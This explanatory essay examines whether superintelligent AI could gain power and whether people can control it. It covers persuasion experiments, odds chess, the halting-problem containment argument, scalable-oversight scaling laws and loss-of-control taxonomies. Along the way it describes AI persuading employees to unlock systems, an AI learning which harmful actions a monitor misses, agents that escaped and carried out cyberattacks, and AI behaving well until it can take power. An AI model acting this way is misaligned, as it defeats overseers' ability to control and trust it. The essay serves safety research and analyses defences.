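Luuk also ran simulations in which agents could test some hypotheses only after confirming others. A test took one unit of time in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one. In some runs, ten important hypotheses also needed authorisation, which made a digital test take 20 times as long and a physical test five times as long. These are the average times the agents took to make every useful discovery open to them:

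| Setting | Agent with b = 0.1 | Agent with b = 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no checks | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with checks | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, no checks | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with checks | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The speed-ups without checks are higher than 6.2 because the share of productive hypotheses changes as the agents work through the list.

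Luuk concludes that authorisation checks slow a superintelligent agent disproportionately. This is true in relative terms, since the digital checks make the more intelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the other agent only 1.6 times as long. But the checks add less time for the more intelligent agent (41 units) than for the other (56 units). Its relative advantage shrinks mainly because a delay increases a short time by a larger proportion than a long one. Even with the checks, the more intelligent agent finishes well before the other one does without them.

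The model also assumes a limit on intelligence. Since b can't exceed 1, no agent can be more than ten times as fast as one with b = 0.1. Luuk chose 0.1 to represent a "regular" agent, but nobody has measured b for human scientists. Measured against a weaker agent with b = 0.009, the limit is 100 times and the simulated digital speed-up is 54.5 times. So the model supports the claim that there is a limit only if intelligence works as the model assumes, and it can't be used to determine how high the limit is.

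The model also wrongly treats every experiment as equally necessary. In the model, intelligence only changes the order in which an agent tests a fixed list of hypotheses. The agent can't think of a hypothesis that isn't on the list, design one experiment that tests fifty hypotheses, or work out an answer by theory. Real research allows such shortcuts. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein program, predicts structures that laboratories used to spend months or years working out. Luuk recognises that better methods could make later tests much faster, but replies that scientists have to test the methods too. That is true, and AlphaFold was trained on decades of laboratory results. But scientists only have to validate a method once, and it can then save them thousands of experiments.

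Nobody in the simulation tries to stop the agent, and the agent can't get around the checks. The question of power is about contests between opponents, and chess provides better evidence about those.

### How much material can skill replace?

In chess at odds, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, so the results show how large a material handicap superior skill can overcome. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a free chess program far stronger than any person, and its developers have built versions specially for these games. The table combines results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

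| Leela starts without | Time per player | Opponents | Leela's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | One grandmaster | 6 wins, 7 draws, 1 loss |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Strong club players up to international masters | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
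| Its queen (the opponent lacks a knight) | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Titled players, including several grandmasters | Ahead against everyone except Jeffery Xiong, who won 20–14 |
| Two knights | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Lower-rated players, several of them children | 1 win, 3 draws, 1 loss |

An extra rook normally decides a game between masters, but Leela still wins games without one by keeping the position so complicated that people eventually overlook something. At rook odds in Jerusalem, no player won with an accuracy score below 97%, and some lost with scores above 90%.

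The results also show how much extra time helps the weaker side. When giving rook odds, Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in fast games but only 2321 in slow ones. A player with that large a rating advantage would be favored by about 30 to one. Leela moved at its fast-game speed in the slow games too, so only the humans had more time to think. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games an international master would break even at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster at knight odds.

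A large advantage in skill can make up for a serious material disadvantage, especially in a fast contest, but it can't make up for every disadvantage. Even a brilliant chess player can't win with only a king, and an AI that controls nothing starts in a similar position. Conflicts outside chess also have no fixed rules, so people could change the terms, bring in allies or refuse to take part.

People could use computers too. The organisers of the queen challenge refused the prize to anyone they suspected of getting help from a chess program, because a player with an extra queen and a good program would almost certainly win. Grace argues that the right comparison is between an AI agent and people who have the latest AI tools. This is a good point, but it depends on people having tools they can trust in a conflict with another AI.

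### Can AI talk people into things?

Persuasion is the most obvious way for an AI to gain access that nobody meant to give it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Models simply told to be persuasive moved people's opinions by about 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Training the models with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points, and tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point. If these trends continue, bigger models will be more persuasive, but the gains will come slowly. Training models specifically to persuade could bring faster gains, since it made one small model about as persuasive as a much larger one.

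*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and skilled people persuaded 6,923 participants in 18,978 conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
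|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI also raised more money than professional canvassers did. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

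The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It persuaded people by making more factual claims, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

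Changing people's opinions gives an AI power only if they act on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can get people to act, in experiments with 14,779 people. A conversation with AI made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. But the methods that changed opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Signing a petition also takes little effort and carries little risk, so it is hard to infer from these results how often AI could persuade an engineer to hand over a password.

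All these experiments paid people to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people who used a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point in a vote. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

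The hidden campaign failed partly because 40% of the people never saw an argument about basic income. Those who saw more of the arguments were no more persuaded, and the group found its chatbot more biased than other users found theirs. These results are reassuring about the risk of secret mass persuasion, at least by a chatbot instructed to be restrained.

But an AI seeking access may need to persuade only one or two people rather than a whole population. Suppose it has a 1% chance of persuading any given employee to break a rule, and 500 employees could each unlock an important system alone. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gives in is over 99%. If the company instead divides the employees into 250 pairs and requires both members of a pair to agree, the chance falls to about 2.5%, even though each employee is as easy to persuade as before. The risk would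 be higher if an employee who gave in helped to persuade their partner, and lower if employees reported the first suspicious message.

### What made humans dominant?

People who expect superintelligence to take control from humans often point out that humans dominate other animals, such as gorillas. This comparison is most persuasive if humans dominate because of their individual intelligence, but many researchers give more credit to culture, the knowledge and skills that people learn from each other.

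*Pathways to cultural adaptation* attributes much of humanity's success to a stock of knowledge too large and complex for one person to invent. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, a population of fairly unintelligent individuals can develop tools over generations that no single genius could. Even the dinner fork went through a series of worse designs. The paper also describes bitter manioc, a root containing cyanide that long soaking and toasting make safe to eat. People can't taste the small amounts of poison that would harm them over many years, so even a clever cook who skipped a step to save time couldn't notice the mistake.

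The number of people and the social connections between them matter too. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) traces human culture to the way hunter-gatherers move between camps and cooperate with people they are not related to. In this kind of society, a good idea has more chances to spread and combine with other ideas.

Vinding (2020) concludes in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that AI can't gain a lead over humans like the one humans have over chimpanzees. That lead came from language and accumulating technology, and the change from having neither to having both can happen only once. People can also use physics and economics to understand a good deal about any future AI, whereas chimpanzees have no concept of either subject.

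A rival view is that thinking contributed more to human dominance. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* describes the theory that humans evolved to fill a "cognitive niche", adapting to new environments mainly by working out solutions. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* cites evidence that culture starts to accumulate only when individuals are good enough at solving problems. Chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from each other, but they have not developed science. Individual intelligence was probably necessary for human dominance, though far from sufficient.

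Vinding seems right that AI won't be as mysterious to people as people are to chimpanzees. But people can understand an opponent and still lose to it, as chess players who knew the rules lost to the chess program Leela. One group can also dominate another without being as far ahead in intelligence as people are of chimpanzees. European empires conquered peoples who were just as intelligent as Europeans, largely because of their weapons, ships and organisation and the diseases they brought. This supports the critics' account of where power comes from, but it gives little reason to think people would be safe from AI.

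Grace uses the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to show what the cultural account implies for AI. The project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She therefore expects an AI somewhat more intelligent than a person to speed up particular projects, but not to outdo a whole society. This is a strong objection to stories in which one slightly superhuman AI quickly invents new weapons and takes over.

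The objection is weaker when applied to large numbers of AIs. Copies of a system can pool what they learn, so they could have the advantages that critics say made humans dominant, perhaps even without being more intelligent than individual people.

The copies would still lack some of the things that give people power in a society. Grace points out that a person's influence depends on being employed, paid, listened to or elected, and that AI systems may have no legal rights and earn money only for their owners. Copies are also likely to share weaknesses, so a trick that works against one may work against all.

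### Where an advantage turns into power quickly

Greater intelligence probably gives an AI power fastest in computing. An AI can test an attack on software in seconds, try thousands of variations at once and use a successful one without asking permission. The OpenAI agents that escaped in 2026 and carried out cyberattacks were well short of superintelligence. According to Luuk, an AI could make automated financial transfers or use stolen credentials to change cloud systems before anyone responded. Whether an attack succeeds still depends on the system, because the AI has to find a flaw, have enough access to exploit it and finish before the defenders react.

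Inventing physical things is slow. Making a new drug molecule takes days or weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. An AI could run many trials at once, but it would still have to wait five years to learn a drug's five-year effects. Some technologies also have little room for improvement. Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* estimates that most machines and energy technology already reach 15–40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency could double at most twice. Grace doubts that AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because small errors grow quickly in chaotic systems, and plans that depend on how millions of people react may run into a similar problem.

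Institutions can slow an AI even when the technology is fast. A bank can require two people to approve a large payment, and a laboratory can require a physical key. These checks work only while people keep them, and Luuk expects that commercial pressure will lead people to give agents broad access and remove approvals that cause delays.

Physics also limits invention more than it limits the use of things that already exist. An AI might wait years for a new kind of factory, but if it had money, it could order parts from an existing one tomorrow and pay people to assemble them. An AI can therefore turn digital power into physical power fairly quickly wherever people, machines and suppliers take instructions through a computer.

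## Can people control a system more intelligent than they are?

An AI could be far better than people at hacking and persuasion and still be under their control, if they could tell what it was about to do and stop it. Some researchers argue that this is impossible in principle. Whether they are right depends partly on what control requires. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish oversight from control and warn that people use both words vaguely. A guard who watches a robbery on a screen, with no phone and no key to the building, has oversight but no control. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines control as the ability to keep or regain command of a situation even when people can't understand the AI or instruct it in the normal way. By this definition, someone who can unplug a machine has some control over it,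 even if they don't understand it at all.

### The argument from the halting problem

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible. They rely on a result about the *halting problem*, the problem of telling whether a program will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program and every input. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to itself and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

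The proof shows that a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose someone has a harm test. It accepts any program with any input, always finishes, and always gives the right answer about whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T that may or may not finish.
3. Write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
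4. The new program does harm if T finishes, and does none if T runs for ever.
5. Apply the harm test to the new program. The answer reveals whether T finishes.
6. This would work for every T, which Turing proved impossible. So the harm test can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. They call a machine containable if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need the harm test.

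Alfonseca and colleagues' proof that a superintelligence cannot be contained is sound, but it doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is and applies equally to office software. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, gives the program that causes the problem in three lines of code. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, and people open apps anyway. Yuan (2021) reports that Alfonseca thinks the limit applies to AGI too, and asks whether anyone could control a human being in all circumstances.

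CSER's main objection is that engineers only need to check the particular program they are working on, so they don't need a test that works on every program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Engineers can also write programs to be easier to check, and CSER argues that they could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This last point is less reassuring now than it was in 2021, because AI agents routinely write and run new programs, and developers train the neural networks behind them to perform well, which doesn't make them easy to check.

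Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate their argument with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them, and in 2021 nobody knew whether about 40 programs with five internal states would ever stop. Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025), in *Turing machines deciders, part I*, report that their online collaboration finished the five-state case in July 2024, after two years of work. Any five-state program that starts on a blank tape and runs for more than 47,176,870 steps will never stop. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes the proof, which a computer checked. Automatic methods handled all but 13 of the 181,385,789 programs it covers.

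A problem with no general solution can still be solved completely for a large class of cases. But doing this for programs with five states took two years, and a modern AI model has billions of adjustable numbers. Alfonseca and colleagues are surely right that a superintelligence would be harder to check than these programs.

The busy beaver project also suggests a way around the theorem. Each of its automatic methods can return "unknown" as well as "halts" or "doesn't halt". A safety test could do the same and block whatever it can't classify. The theorem rules out a test that classifies every program correctly, but it allows one that never passes a harmful program and sometimes rejects a harmless one. A test that blocked everything would meet that standard, so the difficulty is building one that still lets enough useful work through.

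In the 2016 version of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible, without limiting the claim to "total" containment. The 2021 version adds that approximate tests could make the error rate as low as anyone likes, though never zero. Whether a low error rate is good enough depends on the AI being tested. If a test misses one harmful action in a million, an AI that chose harmful actions at random would need about 693,000 attempts to have an even chance of getting one through. An AI intelligent enough to work out which actions the test misses might need only one attempt, so superior intelligence does matter here, but for a reason unrelated to the halting problem.

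### Yampolskiy's uncontrollability thesis

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, defends a broader claim, that people can't fully control advanced AI by any method. Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do for a passenger:

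| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | On the order "Please stop the car!", it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | On the same order, it stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | It guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Without any order, it stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout |

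Further down the table, the passenger is safer from clumsy orders but decides less. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both control and safety. If humans stay in charge, some will give foolish or malicious orders, and if they put the AI in charge, they give up control.

This is a real dilemma, but half of it has little to do with superintelligence. People with malicious aims are also dangerous when they control an army or a lorry, and that doesn't make lorries uncontrollable. Yampolskiy reaches a stronger conclusion because he requires complete safety, arguing that partial safety is worthless when humanity's existence is at stake. There are also many options between obeying every order literally and deciding how the passenger spends the day. A car that stops at the next safe place, and asks if it is unsure, gives up very little control or safety.

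Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two meanings of "impossible": a mathematical proof from stated assumptions, and "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy aims for proof, but *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey he co-wrote, lists the uncontrollability of AI as proved only loosely and "under degenerate conditions". It concludes that results of the halting-problem type rule out guarantees of 100% security, which is a much weaker claim than that people will lose control.

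In the podcast interview that Koçak and colleagues analyse, Yampolskiy compares lasting control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more while it changed itself. They might not be able to recover from even one failure. Koçak and colleagues compare him with LeCun, who expects countermeasures to keep up with threats, as they have with earlier technologies. For instance, a personal AI assistant could filter out manipulative messages from other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk email.

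Humanity can have a good chance of lasting safety without eliminating all risk, provided the yearly risk falls fast enough. If the chance of an irreversible failure stays at 1% a year, humanity has only a 37% chance of getting through a century without one. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of never having such a failure is about 98%. The comparison with perpetual motion therefore holds only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. It might not, since AI keeps getting more capable and more companies keep building it, but that is a forecast about how safety research will compare with the growth of AI capabilities, which an impossibility theorem can't settle.

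### Aguirre's five requirements

Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, argues that superintelligence would absorb power from people instead of granting it to them. Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, says that meaningful human control has five requirements. An AI that runs a power grid shows what they might involve, and how people could fail to meet each one without any superintelligence:

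| Requirement | For the power grid | How people could lose it to a weaker AI |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Engineers can find out why the AI cut off a district | Nobody can fully explain the decisions of today's neural networks |
| Goal modification | They can make it put hospitals before factories | Retraining changes what an AI does, but developers struggle to confirm that it changes the AI's goals |
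| Behavioural boundaries | It never cuts off a hospital | Present-day agents have already escaped their limits |
| Decision override | An engineer can reverse a cut before it does damage | A simple system can act faster than the engineer |
| Emergency shutdown | People can switch it off | They may no longer know how to run the grid without it |

Aguirre gives three arguments that people couldn't meet these requirements with a superintelligence. The first is that control is a contest, and people would face an opponent that is faster and better at strategy. This argument holds only if the AI is very capable and opposes its overseers. The second is that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think too fast and too deeply for people to have much meaningful control over it. The third is that companies under competitive pressure will hand decisions to AI and skimp on safeguards, which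 they could do with any AI good enough to be worth using.

To illustrate the argument about speed, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of the company. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, the equivalent of ten ordinary working weeks. If the chief executive takes an hour to make a decision, the staff wait more than two days. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, finds the analogy quite persuasive. He argues that well-meaning staff would gradually find ways to work around the boss because nothing would get done otherwise.

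The analogy makes a convincing case that a slow person can't approve everything, but a weaker one that the person can't control anything. The chief executive could still set a budget, reserve a few large decisions and have outsiders audit the rest. This works only if the company actually waits for those decisions, and waiting puts it at a disadvantage if competitors don't. In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman expects that companies run by AI could operate much faster than those run by people, and that AI would be easier to manage than staff, who need pay and motivation.

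Aguirre's conclusion is also less absolute than Yampolskiy's. He thinks a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers built formally verified systems with extreme care and expanded the systems' abilities gradually. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. His argument is therefore mainly about what companies are doing now, which they could in principle change.

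Comprehensibility seems the least necessary of his five requirements, since ARCHES defines control as what people still have when comprehension fails. But an off switch does not by itself keep people safe. *Human Control* (2023) sets out formal conditions under which shutdown would do so. The AI has to obey, and the human has to be "vigilant", which means asking for shutdown whenever it is needed. If the AI has become indispensable, even a vigilant human may have no reason to ask for shutdown, because it would do more harm than leaving the AI on.

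*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats control as a property of the whole system around the AI. Stopping an AI that runs services across many institutions may take coordinated action, independent alternatives, and a clear idea of which consequences a shutdown can still prevent. For example, a hospital can quickly turn off its scheduling AI if it has kept paper forms and staff who know how to use them, but without these nobody would dare to turn it off. The AI's intelligence makes little difference in either case.

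### What happens when a weaker system supervises a stronger one?

Nobody can yet test human supervision of a superintelligence, so researchers use a weak AI model in place of the human and a stronger one in place of the superintelligence. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model to do a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and then trained a larger model on those labels. They measured the result as the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

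Gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

Students usually outperformed their teachers. When a model at the level of GPT-2 (2019) taught GPT-4 (2023) language tasks, the student typically recovered about a quarter of the gap between the teacher's performance and what the student could achieve if trained on correct answers. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to let it keep its own confident answers when they differed from the teacher's. The student had already picked up much of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, so it mainly needed the teacher's labels to learn which task to do. With ordinary training, the student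 recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. That is worrying because judging what people want is closer to what a supervisor of advanced AI would have to teach.

Later work helps explain the gains. Moses Charikar and colleagues proved in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) that, in a simplified setting, the student improves on the teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with the teacher's labels. A student that copies every label gains nothing. This is slightly uncomfortable for human supervisors, because the AI improves on them by departing from what they taught, and they may be unable to tell a correction from an error. Burns and colleagues also warned that a superhuman model might be very good at imitating human mistakes, which would make it more likely to learn them.

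Another approach is to have two strong models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and of AI judges from 48% to 76%. But the debaters' advantage was that they could read the stories. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). When the judge lacked information that the debaters had, debate clearly worked better than letting the judge answer alone. The results were mixed when the judge had the same information but was less able, which is the case that matters for superintelligence.

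### How oversight success falls as the gap grows

Joshua Engels and colleagues measured the effect of the gap directly in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had AI models play games in which one side oversees and the other tries to get past it, and gave each model a rating for each role, as in chess. The ratings predict how often the overseer wins:

Chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

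O is the overseer's rating in the game, and S is the rating of the system it oversees. These ratings work like chess ratings, so an overseer rated 400 points below the system wins one game in eleven.

A model's rating in a game depends on its general ability, which Engels and colleagues measured with ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. The game rating is flat for models too weak to play properly, then rises roughly in a straight line, and flattens again when further ability stops helping. An overseer whose general rating is 400 points below its opponent's has a 9% chance of winning if the line's slope is one for both sides, meaning each general point adds one point in the game, and a 24% chance if the slope is one half.

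Engels and colleagues also considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller gaps make each step more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the game favours the overseer enough that it beats an equal opponent ten times in eleven. Across a gap of 400 points, a single step then succeeds 50% of the time, a chain of two steps 58% and a chain of five 48%. For a 400-point gap in general capability, they estimated that the best number of steps would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the hidden-role game Mafia, 10.0% in finding flaws planted in code and 9.4% in war games. The rates were lower for larger gaps.

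These numbers are discouraging, especially since a 400-point gap only means voters prefer the stronger model's replies about ten times in eleven. Nobody knows how many points above people a superintelligence would be, or whether the straight lines would continue that far. The games also leave out much of what human overseers can do. Developers can look inside a model, rerun it repeatedly on the same problem, limit its access and refuse to use it when they are unsure. On the other hand, overseers in a game know they have an opponent, while real overseers may see only good behaviour for years. Losing a game also does no harm, and players can start again.

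### Checking a proof that nobody could have written

Oversight is easier when checking an answer takes much less ability than finding it. Few people can quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can check that 83 and 97 do, even if a superintelligence found them.

Mathematics has taken this furthest. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October and put it into the proof-checking language Lean the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so an AI can't get a bad step accepted by being persuasive. A person can trust the result without following the proof, as long as they check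 that the formal statement expresses the conjecture and trust a fairly small piece of checking software.

But people can know that a theorem is true and still not understand it. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, the committee limits each author to five submissions, makes submissions public with the authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, up from about 800 at each of the two previous conferences.

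A proof checker such as Lean can check any number of proofs, but somebody still has to decide which results matter and what to do with them. STOC's rules address that problem. Because a machine can check the proofs, people can safely use some work they don't understand, as long as they only need it to be correct.

Most decisions need more than that. A proof contains everything required to judge it, and mathematicians can state exactly what it is meant to prove. Other kinds of work lose these advantages one at a time:

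| An AI proposes | What people can check | When they find out whether it was right |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | Every step | At once |
| A program with a precise specification | Whether it meets the specification, but not whether the specification covers everything they care about | Partly at once, partly in use |
| A new drug | Its effects in a trial | After years |
| A peace treaty | Whether the argument for it sounds convincing | Perhaps never, because nobody can see what would have happened without it |

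The halting-problem argument leaves out the difficulty of recognizing harm. The proof represents harm as a single labelled instruction, so the only question is whether the program will reach it. Someone who could predict a program's exact output would still not know whether the molecule it designed is poisonous.

People can often keep more control over a more intelligent AI by asking for work in a form they can check. They might not be able to design a better bridge than the AI, but they can run its plans through independent software that calculates the loads. They can also prefer decisions that are easy to reverse, so that a mistake does less harm. Neither approach helps much with a treaty or with a safety plan for the next generation of AI.

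### Institutions that direct cleverer experts

People already direct experts who know far more than they do. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project without being able to do its physics, and patients who know little anatomy choose surgeons. They do this without checking the work itself. Patients can get a second opinion, licensing boards look at track records, and courts punish negligence. A government can also have one group design a weapon and give another the power to use it.

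These arrangements are good evidence that a gap in ability doesn't by itself prevent control. Yampolskiy quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who treats controlling superintelligence as a version of the ordinary problem of getting an agent to act in someone else's interests. In Gans's account, superintelligence poses a control problem only if it has different interests, wants more resources than weaker agents hold, and has more power than the person who switched it on. A surgeon may meet the first condition but almost never meets the last, since the hospital can call the police if the surgeon refuses to leave the operating theatre.

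The analogy with human experts gets weaker as the AI's lead gets broader. A brilliant surgeon usually knows no more about law than the hospital's lawyers or about fraud than its accountants, so the hospital can use them to check the surgeon's conduct. A superintelligence would be ahead in all these fields at once, though the abilities of current AI systems are still uneven. Second opinions also need to be independent. Two surgeons trained in different places will probably make different mistakes, but copies of an AI tend to share weaknesses, so agreement among a hundred copies may be little more reliable than the opinion of one. Punishment works on people because they fear prison and want to keep their jobs, but it is unclear what would deter an AI.

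Track records are also less reliable for AIs than for human experts. A surgeon who has performed a thousand good operations has little reason to behave differently in the next one, but an AI waiting for a chance to take power would have a reason to behave differently once that chance came.

In some ways AI should be easier to direct than a human expert. Yampolskiy quotes Tobias Baumann, who says developers can set an AI's internal structure, its goals and its contact with the outside world "at will", which no employer can do with staff. This overstates developers' control over goals, since they train neural networks without writing the goals in. But developers can test an AI in a way that a hospital couldn't test a surgeon. They can give it the same problem a thousand times with small changes, and it won't remember the earlier attempts unless they let it.

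Institutions also rely on people who could do the expert's job, or nearly do it. Licensing boards consist largely of doctors, and a court that doubts an engineer calls another engineer. If AI does most of the research and people stop learning how to do it, fewer people each year will be qualified to judge it. STOC's requirement that an author explain the work on video is a small attempt to keep such people in the field.

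## Can control be lost to AI that is not superintelligent?

People lose control of things that have no intelligence. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that car safety regulators use "loss of control" for a skid, and that aviation authorities use it for an aircraft that leaves its intended flight path. People have also lost control of AI systems that fall well short of superintelligence. It is harder to say how much control they could lose to such systems and whether they could regain it.

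### Control as setting and achieving goals

Most definitions of loss of control are about people's control over an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. A lottery winner didn't control the draw, because nobody can win lotteries reliably without cheating.

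On this account, control has four requirements. A delivery company that wants its parcels to arrive on time would need:

- **The ability to set and reset goals.** Managers can decide which parcels should arrive when, and can change the plan if snow closes a road.
- **A working control loop.** The company keeps finding out where its lorries are, deciding what to do and acting on the decision.
- **Enough capacity**, or *requisite variety*, a term from cybernetics. The company has enough lorries for the busiest week of the year and can react quickly enough when one breaks down.
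- **Aligned goals.** The drivers' goals fit the company's wherever the two meet. It doesn't matter if a driver wants to learn the guitar at weekends, but it does matter if a driver wants to finish early and throws parcels over fences.

If any of these fails, the company loses some control. The capacity requirement explains how people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Suppose the editors of a scientific journal can check 100 papers a month and receive 80. Then people start using AI to write papers, and submissions rise to 400 a month. The editors can let the queue grow by 300 papers a month, or they can spend a quarter as long on each paper. Either way, they can no longer publish sound research promptly. No AI decides what the journal publishes, and the AI used to write the papers only has to produce passable text.

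Chin and colleagues report that AI-written papers are already overwhelming research journals, and that courts face a similar problem with fake evidence, which takes much less effort to produce than to check. Editors can recover by adding review capacity or reducing submissions. One open-access archive now accepts review articles in computer science only after peer review elsewhere, and the STOC conference's limit of five submissions per author should also reduce the load.

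This definition of losing control is useful for finding out what has gone wrong, but it is very easy to meet. Chin and colleagues accept that people have been able to lose control in this sense for a long time. Losing control without superintelligence is therefore possible almost by definition, and we can infer little about catastrophe from this.

A claim that control has been lost is incomplete unless it specifies who lost it and at what level. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but not with five. Even after the crew lost control of the ship, the passengers would probably have reached New York if there had been enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation. Similarly, a company can lose control of an AI agent while society keeps control of everything it cares about.

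### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues sort losses of control by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). They distinguish three degrees:

| Degree | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily, costing less than about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost |
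| Strict loss of control | Harm that is as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction |

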